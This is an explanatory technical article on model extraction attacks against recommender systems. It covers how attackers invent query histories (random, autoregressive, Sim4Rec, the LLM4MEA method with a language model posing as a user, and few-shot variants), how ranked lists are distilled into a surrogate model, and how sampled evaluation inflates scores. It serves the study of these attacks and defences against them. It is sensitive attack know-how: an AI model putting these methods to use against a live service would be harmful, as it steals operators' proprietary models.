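# Model extraction attacks on recommender systems and gradient-based defences against them

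## What a recommender reveals and what it means to copy one

A recommender system picks the few items a user is most likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops, video sites and game stores run them. The operator keeps the model and the behavioural data behind it private, but every visitor sees the model's output, a ranked list. In a model extraction attack, an outsider collects many such lists and trains a second model to reproduce them. The deployed recommender is called the target model, and the copy is called the surrogate model. A gradient-based defence changes how the target is trained so that a surrogate trained on its lists performs poorly, while real users still get good recommendations.

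### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Most recommenders represent each item and each user as a vector, a row of numbers learned in training. All the vectors have the same length, commonly 64. *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes an item's score for a user as the inner product of their two vectors, found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The system scores and sorts the catalogue, removes items the user has already had, and returns the k best in order as the top-k list, keeping the scores on the server.

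Even without scores, a ranked list contains a lot of information. A top-100 list from a catalogue of 13,046 games gives the order of 4,950 pairs of games and places each of the 100 above the 12,946 that are not listed. It does not show how large the gap in score is between any two games.

Where the user's vector comes from matters a lot to an attacker. A collaborative filtering model learns one vector for each registered user from that user's past behaviour. The attacker queries the model by naming a user and gets that user's list back, so the attacker needs accounts that the model already covers. LightGCN, a model of this type, computes the vectors by repeatedly averaging over neighbours in the graph that links users to the items they chose.

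A sequential recommender predicts the next item from the ordered list of earlier ones, and it computes the user's vector afresh from whatever list it receives. It therefore accepts any sequence of items, including one that no person ever produced. Zhang and Chen (2024), whose *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* introduced the defence known as Gradient-based Ranking Optimization, treat this ability to process unseen queries as a precondition of the attack. Three sequential models recur in the experiments:

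- NARM reads the history with a recurrent network, which takes the items one at a time and carries a summary forward, and then weighs the items by their importance.
- SASRec uses transformer layers in which each position in the history draws only on the positions before it.
- BERT4Rec has a similar build but looks in both directions, and it learns by filling in items that the training procedure has hidden.

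### Extraction as an optimisation problem

Write f for the target model and θ for its weights, which the attacker cannot see. Write g for the surrogate and φ for its weights, which the attacker chooses. With X for the set of queries and D for some measure of distance between two answers, extraction is the problem

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{x \in X} D\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, g_{\phi}(x)\big)$$

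In words, the attacker chooses the surrogate weights that bring the surrogate's answers as close as possible to the target's on the attacker's queries. Zhang and Chen write D as the absolute difference between the two outputs, which must be shorthand, because subtracting one list of item numbers from another is meaningless. In practice, D is a ranking loss that compares the target's list with the surrogate's scores, which the attacker can read because the surrogate runs on the attacker's machine. Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems*, also sum over every opening stretch of a history, so one fake history of 50 items supplies 50 terms.

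The formula measures distance only on X. To be useful to the attacker, a copy must also behave like the target on real users' histories, which the minimisation does not guarantee. An attacker whose queries look nothing like real behaviour could push the sum close to zero and still have a poor copy. For this reason, much of the research on attacks is about how to choose X.

### From classifiers to recommenders

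Extraction started with classifiers that companies rent out over the internet. Some, such as logistic regression, are very easy to copy. A logistic regression returns a probability, and undoing its last step (a fixed, known function) turns each answer into a linear equation in the unknown weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that exact recovery takes one to four queries per parameter. Deep networks are harder to recover this way, so attackers usually train a substitute on the target's answers instead. Knockoff Nets did this for image classifiers, using pictures similar to the training data. MAZE did it without such pictures. It generates inputs on which the copy and the target disagree most, and uses the target's answers to estimate how to change those inputs further.

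Neither method transfers well to recommenders. Yue, He and colleagues (2021) describe three obstacles in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*. Item numbers can't be changed by tiny amounts the way images can. Substitute data are hard to find because catalogues differ between platforms. The target also returns a ranking instead of the probabilities a classifier would return. They addressed these obstacles by building fake histories from the target's own recommendations.

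Later work, such as *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), credits them with the first data-free extraction framework for recommenders, in which the attacker has none of the target's training data. Zhu and colleagues, however, classify the 2021 method as an adversarial attack and say they were the first to treat model stealing formally. Older attacks on recommenders also trained surrogates, but they used large amounts of the target's training data and did not try to match the target's answers.

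### What the attacker knows

In the 2021 setting, the attacker doesn't know the target's weights, its training data or even the popularity of the items. The attacker does know the catalogue and, in the main experiments, the target's architecture, for example that it is a SASRec. Yue and colleagues also run a separate test in which the architecture is unknown.

The attacker also has a query budget. Yue and colleagues set it at 5,000 sequences, but they record a new top-100 list after each item in a sequence. Their fake histories for the film dataset MovieLens-1M run to 200 items, so the budget yields about a million lists. For the two datasets where they use 50-item histories, it yields about 250,000. An operator who counts requests would therefore see far more than 5,000.

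Other papers hand the attacker more:

- Item descriptions. Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4MEA*, assume that titles and categories are visible, as they are on any shop page. Their attack needs this, because a language model plays the user and has to read what it is choosing from.
- Some real histories. The same paper has a "data-limited" variant with short sequences from a few users. Zhang and Liu give the attacker 10% of the real data or less, and use it only to steer the making of fake histories, never to train the surrogate directly. How the attacker came by the data they leave open.
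- Data from a similar service. Zhu and colleagues work with collaborative filtering, where fake histories are no help. Their attacker holds a tenth of the target's data, may request lists for the users in it, and may also own records of other users choosing from the same items, as a competitor would.

In any of these cases, the attacker may or may not know the recommender's architecture. Zhang and Chen assume that the attacker and defender don't know each other's models, but their main test uses identical architectures because that is the worst case for the defender.

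The data-free attacker starts with the least information, so operators should worry most when this kind of attack succeeds. The attack still requires a service that accepts thousands of invented histories. On an ordinary website, the attacker would have to build each history by clicking on items one at a time, through accounts that the operator can monitor.

### Recommending well and agreeing with the target

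A surrogate can succeed in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can recommend well, meaning that it predicts what real users choose next, or it can agree with the target, meaning that it returns the same items. Suppose a user's history ends just before she chose item C, and the two models return these lists for it:

| Rank | Target | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | F |
| 3 | C | A |
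| 4 | D | G |
| 5 | E | H |

The hit ratio, HR@K, is 1 if the item the user chose is among the top K and 0 otherwise. Both models score 1 at K = 5. With a single true item per user, HR@K equals Recall@K, and some papers use that name.

NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the true item's position in the list. With one true item at rank r, it equals 1/log₂(r + 1) if r is at most K, and 0 otherwise. The target ranks C third and scores 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5, while the surrogate ranks it first and scores 1. Papers report both measures as averages over all test users, and together they describe a model's utility, meaning how well it serves the people who use it.

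Agreement@K is the share of the target's top K items that also appear in the surrogate's top K, regardless of which item the user chose. The lists have A and C in common, so Agreement@5 is 2/5 = 0.4, and Agreement@1 is 0 because the first items differ. By these numbers, the surrogate is a better recommender than the target but a poor copy of it. Agreement@K also doesn't depend on the order within the K items, so a surrogate that returned E, D, C, B, A would score a perfect 1 at K = 5. Most papers report it at K = 1 and K = 10, which partly reveals differences in order.

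The gap also appears in real experiments. When Yue and colleagues copied a BERT4Rec trained on data from the game store Steam, using histories of randomly chosen games, the surrogate's Recall@10 was 0.838 against the target's 0.846. But Agreement@10 was only 0.490, and the two models ranked the same game first for about one user in five. In Zhang and Liu's experiments, a surrogate of the same architecture on the same data scored slightly higher than its target, with a Recall@10 of 0.853 against 0.846, while agreeing with it on 67% of the top ten. They suggest this may be because the target's training data is noisy, so training on the target's lists works better than training on the raw histories. This explanation is a guess, and a difference of 0.007 is weak evidence.

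An attacker who plans to run a competing service needs a copy with high utility, while one who plans to rehearse manipulations on the copy needs high agreement. Full agreement is an unrealistic standard in either case. In the *LLM4MEA* experiments, surrogates trained on a limited subset of the target's real training data reached an Agreement@10 of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the dataset and architecture.

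### A hundred items or the whole catalogue

The papers on attacks and on defence calculate HR and NDCG differently. The attack papers on sequential recommenders (Yue and colleagues, Zhang and Liu, and *LLM4MEA*) rank the item the user actually chose against 100 other items drawn at random. In their paper on defence, Zhang and Chen rank it against the entire catalogue, arguing that sampling may bias the result.

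The sampled version gives far higher scores. To count as a hit at K = 10, the true item must beat at least 91 of the 100 random items. In the full version it must beat all but nine items in the catalogue, including the strongest competitors, which are nearly always missing from a random hundred. If the item's true rank is r in a catalogue of N, a randomly drawn competitor outranks it with probability (r − 1)/(N − 1), and the number of sampled competitors above it follows a binomial distribution, as *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling* (2024) explains. For a game ranked 500th of the 13,046 on Steam, that probability is 3.8%, so on average about four of the hundred sampled games rank above it. It reaches the sampled top ten more than 99% of the time, despite being far outside the top ten in the full ranking. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation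 of Recommender Systems* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which an item ranked 1,490th of 10,000 still has over a 90% chance of reaching the top 20 against 100 sampled items.

Sampling inflates the scores and, more seriously, can change which of two models scores higher. Krichene and Rendle showed this in 2020 and advised avoiding sampled measures where possible. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) recounts the dispute that followed. The sampling method also matters. According to *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022), the original BERT4Rec evaluation sampled popular items more often, which generally makes the test harder than uniform sampling does.

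A hit ratio of 0.85 in an attack paper and a much lower one in the defence paper may describe equally good models, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Agreement@K avoids this problem because it compares the original model's list with the copy's and uses neither the true item nor sampled items.

### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence on sequential recommenders comes from five public datasets. The two MovieLens sets contain film ratings, Steam contains users' records from the game store, and Beauty and Games come from Amazon product reviews. Researchers convert the ratings into a chronological list of the items each user chose. They set aside the last two items in each list, one for validation and one for testing.

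| Dataset | Density | Items | Users | Average history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 4.84% | 3,416 | 6,040 | 165.5 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.79% | 18,345 | 138,493 | 144.3 |
| Steam | 0.10% | 13,046 | 334,542 | 12.6 |
| Amazon Games | 0.04% | 23,464 | 29,341 | 9.6 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.02% | 54,542 | 40,226 | 8.8 |

Density is the share of all possible user-item pairs that occur in the data, or the average history length divided by the number of items. (For Games, the *LLM4MEA* paper reports the equivalent of 0.05%, but its own counts give 0.04%.) Density varies widely between datasets. A MovieLens-1M user has rated about one film in twenty, while a typical Beauty customer has interacted with nine of more than 54,000 products, and only about seven remain for training after two are held out. Zhu and colleagues also use MovieLens-1M, but they add a grocery dataset called Ta-feng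 and take their Steam data from a different source, so their Steam results are not directly comparable with the others.

In all of these papers, the researchers trained the target models themselves on the public data. None attacked a live commercial service, whose catalogue might contain tens of millions of items and whose model would keep changing while the attacker queried it.

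## How attackers generate the user histories they query with

An attacker with no real user histories has to invent them, and the quality of the copied model depends heavily on how the attacker does this. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) lists autoregressive querying, graph neural networks and large language models as the techniques attackers now use. Picking items at random is much cruder, but it is surprisingly hard to beat on some datasets.

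### Random and autoregressive histories

Yue and colleagues compared two generators. The random generator draws each item uniformly from the catalogue. After each item, the attacker records the target model's top-100 list for the history so far.

Autoregressive generation builds the history out of the target's own recommendations:

1. Pick one item at random from the catalogue and submit it as a one-item history.
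2. Record the top-100 list that comes back.
3. Draw one item from that list and add it to the end of the history.
4. Submit the longer history, and continue until it reaches a fixed length (200 items for MovieLens-1M, 50 for Steam and Beauty).

This works because sequential recommenders are trained to predict the next item in real histories, so the lists they return contain items that real users would probably have chosen next. A history built from these lists contains some of the patterns in the training data, even though the attacker has never seen that data. Language models generate text similarly, by repeatedly adding a likely next word.

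The attacker samples an item from the list instead of always taking the first, which would produce the same history every time from the same starting point. Yue and colleagues found that favouring items near the top worked about as well as sampling uniformly. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, from February 2026, still generates its queries this way and changes only how the surrogate learns from the answers.

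In the main test, each generator produced 5,000 histories, and the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. The table lists Agreement@10 scores, first for the random generator and then for the autoregressive one.

| Dataset | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.605 / 0.747 | 0.516 / 0.662 | 0.488 / 0.593 |
| Steam | 0.642 / 0.722 | 0.556 / 0.702 | 0.490 / 0.667 |
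| Beauty | 0.511 / 0.425 | 0.213 / 0.357 | 0.043 / 0.291 |

The average is 0.574 for autoregressive histories and 0.452 for random ones, but recommendation quality hardly differs. On the lenient test against 100 random items, the surrogates' Recall@10 averaged over the nine cases is 0.683 with autoregressive histories and 0.686 with random ones, compared with 0.724 for the targets. Yue and colleagues report that the surrogates reach about 94.5% of the target's Recall@10.

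Their explanation is that the target's list for a random history still reflects which items go with the last one clicked, and the surrogate can learn this even if the history makes no sense as a whole. An attacker who just wants a working recommender therefore gains little from the autoregressive method. It is useful to an attacker who needs the copy to return the same items as the target.

### What 5,000 histories cost in requests

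On MovieLens-1M, the budget of 5,000 histories yields about a million lists, roughly one for each rating in the dataset. Collecting them at one request per second would take more than eleven days.

An autoregressive attacker also has to wait for each answer before choosing the next item, so a 200-item history takes about 200 requests in a row. The attacker can still build many histories in parallel. Random histories can all be written in advance.

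Yue and colleagues argue that autoregressive queries are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary behaviour. The choice of items may well look ordinary, but on sparse datasets the length of the histories doesn't. Every fake history has 50 items, while the average Beauty customer has about nine and the average Steam user about 13. Thousands of new accounts that all stop at exactly 50 items would be easy to spot. An attacker could vary the lengths, but would get fewer lists from each account with a shorter history.

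### Exposure bias and why random histories sometimes win

For NARM on Beauty, random histories produced a better copy than autoregressive ones, probably because of exposure bias. Users can only choose from the tiny part of the catalogue that a recommender shows them, so some items are rarely or never chosen. Autoregressive histories have the same bias, because every item after the first comes from one of the target's lists.

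Zhao and colleagues, who developed the LLM4MEA attack, counted how many items in each round of recommendations from a NARM trained on Beauty had not appeared in any earlier round. With autoregressive querying, almost no new items appeared after 50 rounds.

These gaps matter because the surrogate must learn a vector for every item. If an item never appears in a fake history, the attacker has no evidence of how the target responds to a user who chose it, and real users choose such items. On MovieLens-1M, the fake histories have a million places for only 3,416 films, so gaps are less likely than on Beauty, where 5,000 histories of 50 items have 250,000 places for 54,542 products. When Beauty histories are filled by uniform random draws, the average product appears 4.6 times and only about 1% of products never appear.

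Random histories are weak because nothing connects one item to the next. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the frequencies of single items and adjacent pairs in generated histories diverged from those in real data. Their own attack had 65% lower divergence than the autoregressive method on single items and 5% lower on pairs. Compared with random histories, its divergence was 11% lower on single items and 16% lower on pairs.

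Judging by these averages, random histories seem closer to real data in the items they contain, while autoregressive histories seem closer in which items follow one another. This doesn't hold for every dataset, since on Steam random histories were the furthest from the real data.

Item order also has little effect on the output of some targets. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the items in the input histories and measured how much of the top-100 list stayed the same. For BERT4Rec, the overlap was 98.6% on Beauty and 65.7% on Steam. On Beauty, it was 74% for NARM and 80% for SASRec. If order barely affects the target's output, the lack of meaningful order in random histories matters little.

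It is less clear how often random histories beat autoregressive ones, because papers report different results for the same comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that random histories did better on Beauty for all three architectures: 0.626 against 0.321 for NARM, 0.641 against 0.597 for SASRec, and 0.701 against 0.244 for BERT4Rec. Yue and colleagues got 0.043 from random histories for BERT4Rec, with the same number of histories and nominally the same dataset.

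Both teams drew items uniformly, so the generator can't explain the gap between 0.043 and 0.701. During training, Zhao and colleagues judged a surrogate by how well its whole list matched the target's, whereas the 2021 method checked it against a single item sampled from the target's list. The target models also differed in quality. Neither paper isolates the cause. Both find that random histories work best for NARM on Beauty, but for the other two architectures the result seems to depend on details of training.

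### Sim4Rec: penalties and a search for disagreement

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) start *Sim4Rec* with their finding that autoregressively generated histories lean heavily towards popular items and often repeat items. Some histories consisted almost entirely of one repeated item.

Their first remedy changes how the attacker draws from the target's list. An item that has appeared f times in the histories generated so far has a weight of 1/(f + 1) in the draw if f is less than 3. From three appearances onwards, another formula gives even smaller weights. If the item is already in the current history, its probability is halved. These penalties spread the choices more evenly, but only among the items in the lists that the target returns.

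The attacker then trains a generator, a recurrent network that learns to produce histories like these by itself. After that, the generator and the surrogate work against each other:

- The generator earns a reward for histories on which the surrogate's ranking fits the target's list badly.
- The surrogate trains on those histories until its ranking fits better.
- The generator looks for new histories on which the two models still differ.

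MAZE's search for disagreement doesn't work on item numbers, so Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which choices that led to a high reward become more likely. They also mix each new batch with 99 times as many older histories to keep the surrogate from forgetting what it learned earlier.

The tests used a budget of 1,000 queries, a fifth of the usual 5,000. When the target and the copy were both SASRec models, Sim4Rec raised Agreement@10 from the plain autoregressive method's 0.502 to 0.723 on MovieLens-1M, from 0.502 to 0.645 on Steam, and from 0.125 to 0.242 on Beauty. When both were NARM models, the gains were only 0.021 to 0.034.

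Sim4Rec can need considerably fewer queries than the autoregressive method. When the attacker trained a SASRec model to copy a NARM model on the Beauty dataset, Sim4Rec reached 0.374 with 2,000 queries, while the autoregressive method needed 5,000 to reach about the same score.

Wang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn, across twelve combinations of dataset and architecture. Removing the penalised histories and the training on them lowered Agreement@10 by 0.147 on average, while removing the search for disagreement lowered it by 0.065. Searching only for disagreement tends to find histories unlike any in the training data, and a surrogate that matches the target on those histories is of little use for real users.

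The penalties don't help against every target. With the adversarial search removed, NARM copies trained on penalised histories scored 0.653 on MovieLens-1M, 0.604 on Steam and 0.320 on Beauty, while those trained on plain autoregressive histories scored 0.689, 0.611 and 0.364. For SASRec, the penalised histories were clearly better even without the search. Wang and colleagues don't explain this difference, so it isn't safe to assume that less popular, less repetitive histories always make better queries.

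Collaborative filtering models such as LightGCN take a user as input instead of a history. In *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) attack these models by inventing interactions between users and items and training a graph-based surrogate on them. They report a 17.4% improvement on LightGCN over PTQ, an existing method that requires real data.

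### LLM4MEA: a language model in place of the user

Zhao and colleagues keep the autoregressive loop, but instead of drawing the next item from the list at random, they have a language model choose it (GPT-4o mini in the main experiments). They prompt the model to act as a user with certain tastes and give it the titles of earlier items and the target's current recommendations. The model replies with the title of its choice.

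Two components are meant to keep the simulated user consistent:

- Memory compression shortens a long history by keeping only its beginning and end, in equal halves. Zhao and colleagues base this on the finding in psychology that people remember the start and end of a series best. It also keeps the prompt short.
- Preference stabilisation begins once the history has reached a set length. The language model summarises the user's tastes from the items so far, and the summary goes into later prompts. Without it, small odd choices could add up and the simulated user's tastes could drift.

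The language model itself favours items near the top of a list. When Zhao and colleagues gave it lists of 100 randomly chosen products, 70% of its choices came from the first 30 positions. They therefore shuffle the target's list before showing it to the language model. Shuffling improved Agreement@10 by about 4% on average across the data-free tests.

None of this removes exposure bias, because the language model still chooses from the target's recommendations. To cover the rest of the catalogue, Zhao and colleagues add histories of items drawn uniformly at random. They calculate how many of these histories they need using the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to collect a given number of different items.

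Suppose the catalogue has N items and the attacker has already drawn j different ones. The next draw is new with probability (N − j)/N, so the next new item takes N/(N − j) draws on average. New items come almost every time at first. With half the catalogue covered, each takes two draws, and at 90% it takes ten. Adding up the waits until the attacker has m different items gives

$$E[K] = N \sum_{i=N-m+1}^{N} \frac{1}{i}$$

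Here K is the number of draws. For m = 0.9N, the coverage that Zhao and colleagues chose, the sum is about ln 10, or 2.3. Covering 90% of Beauty's 54,542 products therefore takes about 125,600 draws. Covering all of them would take about 626,000, five times as many, which is a good reason to stop at 90%.

At 50 items each, 125,600 draws fill about 2,500 histories. Every experiment used 5,000 histories in total, so by this formula about half of the Beauty histories would be purely random. The same calculation gives about 1,080 random histories for Games and 600 for Steam.

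The language model is cheap to run. Attacking NARM on Beauty used 102 million tokens (the units of text providers charge for), cost $7.69 and took under two hours. This attack used a shortcut in which the model picks five items from each list, and picking one at a time raises the cost to about $38. These figures exclude the cost of the accounts and requests an attacker would need to query a real service.

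Across the nine data-free tests, Zhao and colleagues report an Agreement@10 37.7% higher than with the autoregressive method and 11.0% higher than with random histories. The 37.7% depends heavily on Beauty, where the autoregressive method did badly. On Steam, the improvement over that method was under 5%.

### How much of the gain comes from the language model

In LLM4MEA, a language model chooses the items and the attacker adds random histories. Zhao and colleagues also tested the language-model agent without the random histories, which helps to separate the two effects. The table shows Agreement@10. The last three rows are averages over NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec.

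| Test | Autoregressive | Agent alone | Random alone | Agent plus random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NARM on Beauty | 0.321 | 0.400 | 0.626 | 0.639 |
| Beauty, average | 0.387 | 0.436 | 0.656 | 0.678 |
| Games, average | 0.561 | 0.595 | 0.560 | 0.633 |
| Steam, average | 0.747 | 0.756 | 0.665 | 0.781 |

For NARM on Beauty, replacing the random draw with the agent raises the score by 0.079, and adding random histories to the agent's raises it by another 0.239. But random histories alone score 0.626, only 0.013 below the full method, so in this case an attacker can get nearly all of the advantage over the 2021 attack without a language model.

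The agent looks more useful on Games, where it adds about 0.034 to the autoregressive score and the random histories add a further similar amount. On Steam, the agent adds only 0.009, but random histories alone do much worse than either method that follows the target's recommendations. The combination has the best average on all three datasets, which makes sense if the random histories cover the catalogue and the other histories supply realistic sequences.

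The main results don't include a test of plain autoregressive histories mixed with random ones. This test would involve no language-model fees and would show whether the mixture needs an agent at all. Without it, the results support mixing in random histories much more strongly than they support using a language model.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the attack on NARM and Beauty with three smaller language models. The full method's Agreement@10 was 0.634 with Mistral-7B, 0.618 with Phi-3-Small and 0.603 with Llama-3-8B. Random histories generated without a language model scored 0.626, higher than the full method with Phi-3-Small or Llama-3-8B.

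The agent compares better with random histories on Agreement@1. All four language models score higher than the 0.439 of random histories, with results from 0.448 to 0.496. The agent may therefore help the surrogate match the target's top recommendation, even where it does little to improve agreement across the top ten. But the results have no error margins, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

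### Starting from a few real histories

Some attackers have a little real data, which can greatly improve their results. In Zhao and colleagues' data-limited tests, short real histories raised the autoregressive method's Agreement@10 for BERT4Rec on Beauty from 0.244 to 0.614.

A simple way to get more user histories from a small sample is to alter the ones already observed. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on recommenders built from language models. The attacker swaps items in observed histories, deletes some, or keeps only part of the sequence. The attacker then queries the target once for each altered history and trains the surrogate on the observed and altered histories together.

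Zhang and Liu put the real data to a different use. Their few-shot attack uses it to learn how users respond to recommendations. They cut each real history into shorter ones and ask the target for a list after each cut. Sometimes the item the user actually chose next is on the list, and sometimes it isn't. The attacker trains two components on these cases:

- A sampler learns from the cases where the user's next item was on the list. It estimates which recommended item a user with a given history would choose, so the attacker no longer has to draw from the list at random.
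- A switch, which Zhang and Liu call the synthesis determinant signal, predicts whether the next item will come from the list at all. If not, the attacker draws one from the whole catalogue.

The switch addresses exposure bias within each history. LLM4MEA keeps its random items in separate histories, whereas the few-shot attack can follow the target's recommendations for several steps, jump to an unrelated item, and continue from there. This is closer to how real users behave, since they also find items by searching or following links from elsewhere.

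With 5,000 generated histories and 10% of the real data, the few-shot attack reached an average Agreement@10 of 0.643 over nine tests, compared with 0.570 for autoregressive histories and 0.450 for random ones. Its gain over autoregressive histories was 0.012 or less in five of the nine tests. The largest gains were on Beauty, where agreement rose from 0.410 to 0.651 for NARM and from 0.285 to 0.520 for BERT4Rec.

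Zhang and Liu also changed the loss used to train the surrogate, but this explains little of the improvement. With the new loss and ordinary autoregressive histories, NARM on Beauty reached 0.426. The new way of generating histories raised this by 0.225, to 0.651.

The attack needs little real data. For NARM on Beauty, Agreement@10 was 0.618 with 1% of the data, 0.628 with 5% and 0.648 with 10%. If the percentage refers to users, 1% of Beauty is about 400 customers, whose data an attacker might get from a small leak or by paying volunteers.

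It's less certain that the two components learned much about users from so little data. On Steam, the switch scored between 0.51 and 0.57, where random guessing would score 0.5. On Beauty, it scored between 0.70 and 0.81, but this could partly be because customers there seldom choose any of the 100 recommended products from the more than 54,000 available, so guessing "not on the list" would usually be right.

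In that case, the main benefit on Beauty may come from putting more random items into the histories, which requires no real data. One could test this by drawing items at random from both the target's list and the catalogue, switching between them at a fixed rate. Zhang and Liu compare their attack only with histories drawn entirely from the catalogue and histories that take every item after the first from the target's lists.

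## How ranked lists are turned into a working copy

After querying, the attacker has a few thousand invented histories and the list that the target returned at each step of each one. The attacker then trains the surrogate to return the same lists, in a process called distillation. Standard distillation methods for classifiers need probabilities, which a recommender doesn't return.

### Why ordinary distillation fails on a bare list

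Suppose a target gives three games probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. A copy trained on these numbers learns that the first two games are nearly interchangeable and that the third is a poor match. Probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% would produce the same ranked list. An attacker who has only the list therefore lacks the probabilities needed for the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which multiplies each of the target's probabilities by the logarithm of the copy's probability for the same item.

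Assigning the first item a probability of 100% and all others zero ignores the other 99 places in a top-100 list. Comparing the two models' lists directly doesn't work either. Training lowers the loss through tiny changes to the surrogate's weights, but such changes almost never alter a sorted list, so the comparison wouldn't show the attacker which changes to make.

The attacker can read the surrogate's scores, which change smoothly with its weights. Yue and colleagues therefore built a loss based on whether those scores rank the items in the same order as the target does.

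### The pairwise hinge loss

Write s₁, s₂, …, sₖ for the surrogate's scores of the k listed items, in the order in which the target ranked them. The attacker also draws k items uniformly at random as "negatives", which stand for items the target did not recommend. Their surrogate scores are n₁, …, nₖ. The loss for one list is

$$L = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\; s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1) \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\; n_i-s_i+\lambda_2)$$

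The first sum covers order within the list, where each item must score at least λ₁ higher than the one directly below it. The second covers membership of the list, where each listed item must score at least λ₂ higher than the negative paired with it. Both sums are hinge losses, meaning that a pair adds to the loss only when it misses its margin, and the amount added is the size of the shortfall.

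Suppose a surrogate scores items 1 to 6 in a catalogue at 2.2, 1.5, 1.8, 0.4, 1.9 and 0.5. The target's list is items 1, 2, 3, and the negatives are items 4, 5, 6. The margins are 0.5 for order and 1.0 for membership, the values that Yue and colleagues used for Steam.

| Comparison | Lead required | Actual lead | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 1 over item 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Item 2 over item 3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
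| Item 1 over item 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Item 2 over item 5 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Item 3 over item 6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

The summed loss is 2.2. Only two comparisons contribute to it, and both involve item 2, which the surrogate scores below item 3 and the unlisted item 5. A training step would raise the score of item 2 and lower the scores of items 3 and 5.

Yue and colleagues average the comparisons within each part, which gives 0.8/2 + 1.4/3, or about 0.87. Gradient-based Ranking Optimization sums them instead. For a list of 100 items, averaging divides the two sums by 99 and 100, so the two versions differ almost entirely in scale. The scale matters when a trainer adds this loss to another one.

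The loss makes few comparisons per list. In the example, item 5 also outscores item 3, but this doesn't affect the loss because item 5 is paired with item 2. An attacker who draws new negatives at every step will eventually catch such errors.

The margins also impose a spacing on the surrogate's scores that is unrelated to the target's. To bring the order part to zero on a top-100 list with a margin of 0.5, the surrogate must score each item at least 0.5 above the next, which puts the first at least 49.5 above the last. The target's real scores might have one clear favourite followed by 99 near-ties. The right margins aren't obvious in advance, and Yue and colleagues set them separately for each dataset, using 0.75 and 1.5 for MovieLens-1M and 0.5 for both on Beauty. An attacker with no real data would have to guess them or tune them on the target's answers.

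This loss has become the standard one. Zhao and colleagues reused it for LLM4MEA, and several later losses keep it as a component.

### More training examples from each history

Yue and colleagues cut each fake history into prefixes, consisting of the first two items, the first three, and so on up to the whole history. Each prefix becomes a training example, whereas using only the final list would give one example per history, even for a history of 200 items. The attacker already has a list for each prefix, so the extra examples require no further requests.

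A history of T items gives T − 1 examples, so the attacker uses nearly every recorded list. Yue and colleagues train in batches of 128, so one pass through the MovieLens examples takes about 7,800 steps.

Prefixes also expose the surrogate to short histories. A surrogate trained only on complete 50-item histories would have no examples of what the target recommends to a typical Beauty customer, whose history is shorter.

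However, the examples overlap heavily. A history's 150-item and 151-item prefixes differ by one item, and the target's lists for them may be almost the same. Lists for a million prefixes from 5,000 histories therefore contain much less information than lists for a million separate users would.

### Scoring the whole order at once

Wang and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss in Sim4Rec with one that looks at the entire list. Imagine drawing items one at a time without putting them back, where an item with score s has a chance proportional to eˢ. The surrogate's scores then imply a probability of drawing exactly the target's list in exactly the target's order:

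$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{s_j}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{n_j}}$$

Here N is the number of negatives. The loss is −ln p, so training makes the target's list as likely as possible.

With the six items above, the chance of drawing item 1 first is 0.307, the chance that item 2 comes next is 0.220, and the chance that item 3 follows is 0.381. Their product is p = 0.026, which gives a loss of 3.66. A surrogate that gave all six items the same score would have p = 1/120 and a loss of 4.79.

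This version has no margins to tune. It also compares every listed item with every negative, so item 5 is compared with item 3 as well as item 2. The loss never reaches zero, because wider gaps always make the target's order a little more likely. Its contribution to Sim4Rec's results is hard to judge, because the ablations described earlier removed parts of the query generation but not the loss.

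### Giving more weight to the top of the list

The pairwise loss treats a swap between the first and second items exactly like a swap between the 99th and 100th. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* replaces the missing probabilities with invented ones that decline down the list. The item in position j gets the value α^(j−1), with α between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns the values into probabilities:

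$$p_j = \frac{\exp(\alpha^{j-1}/\tau)}{\sum_{t=1}^{k}\exp(\alpha^{t-1}/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities differ. The attacker converts the surrogate's scores into probabilities q in a similar way and measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) over the list, which is zero when the two distributions match. The final loss mixes this with the pairwise loss:

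$$L = \mu\,L_{\text{pair}} + (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

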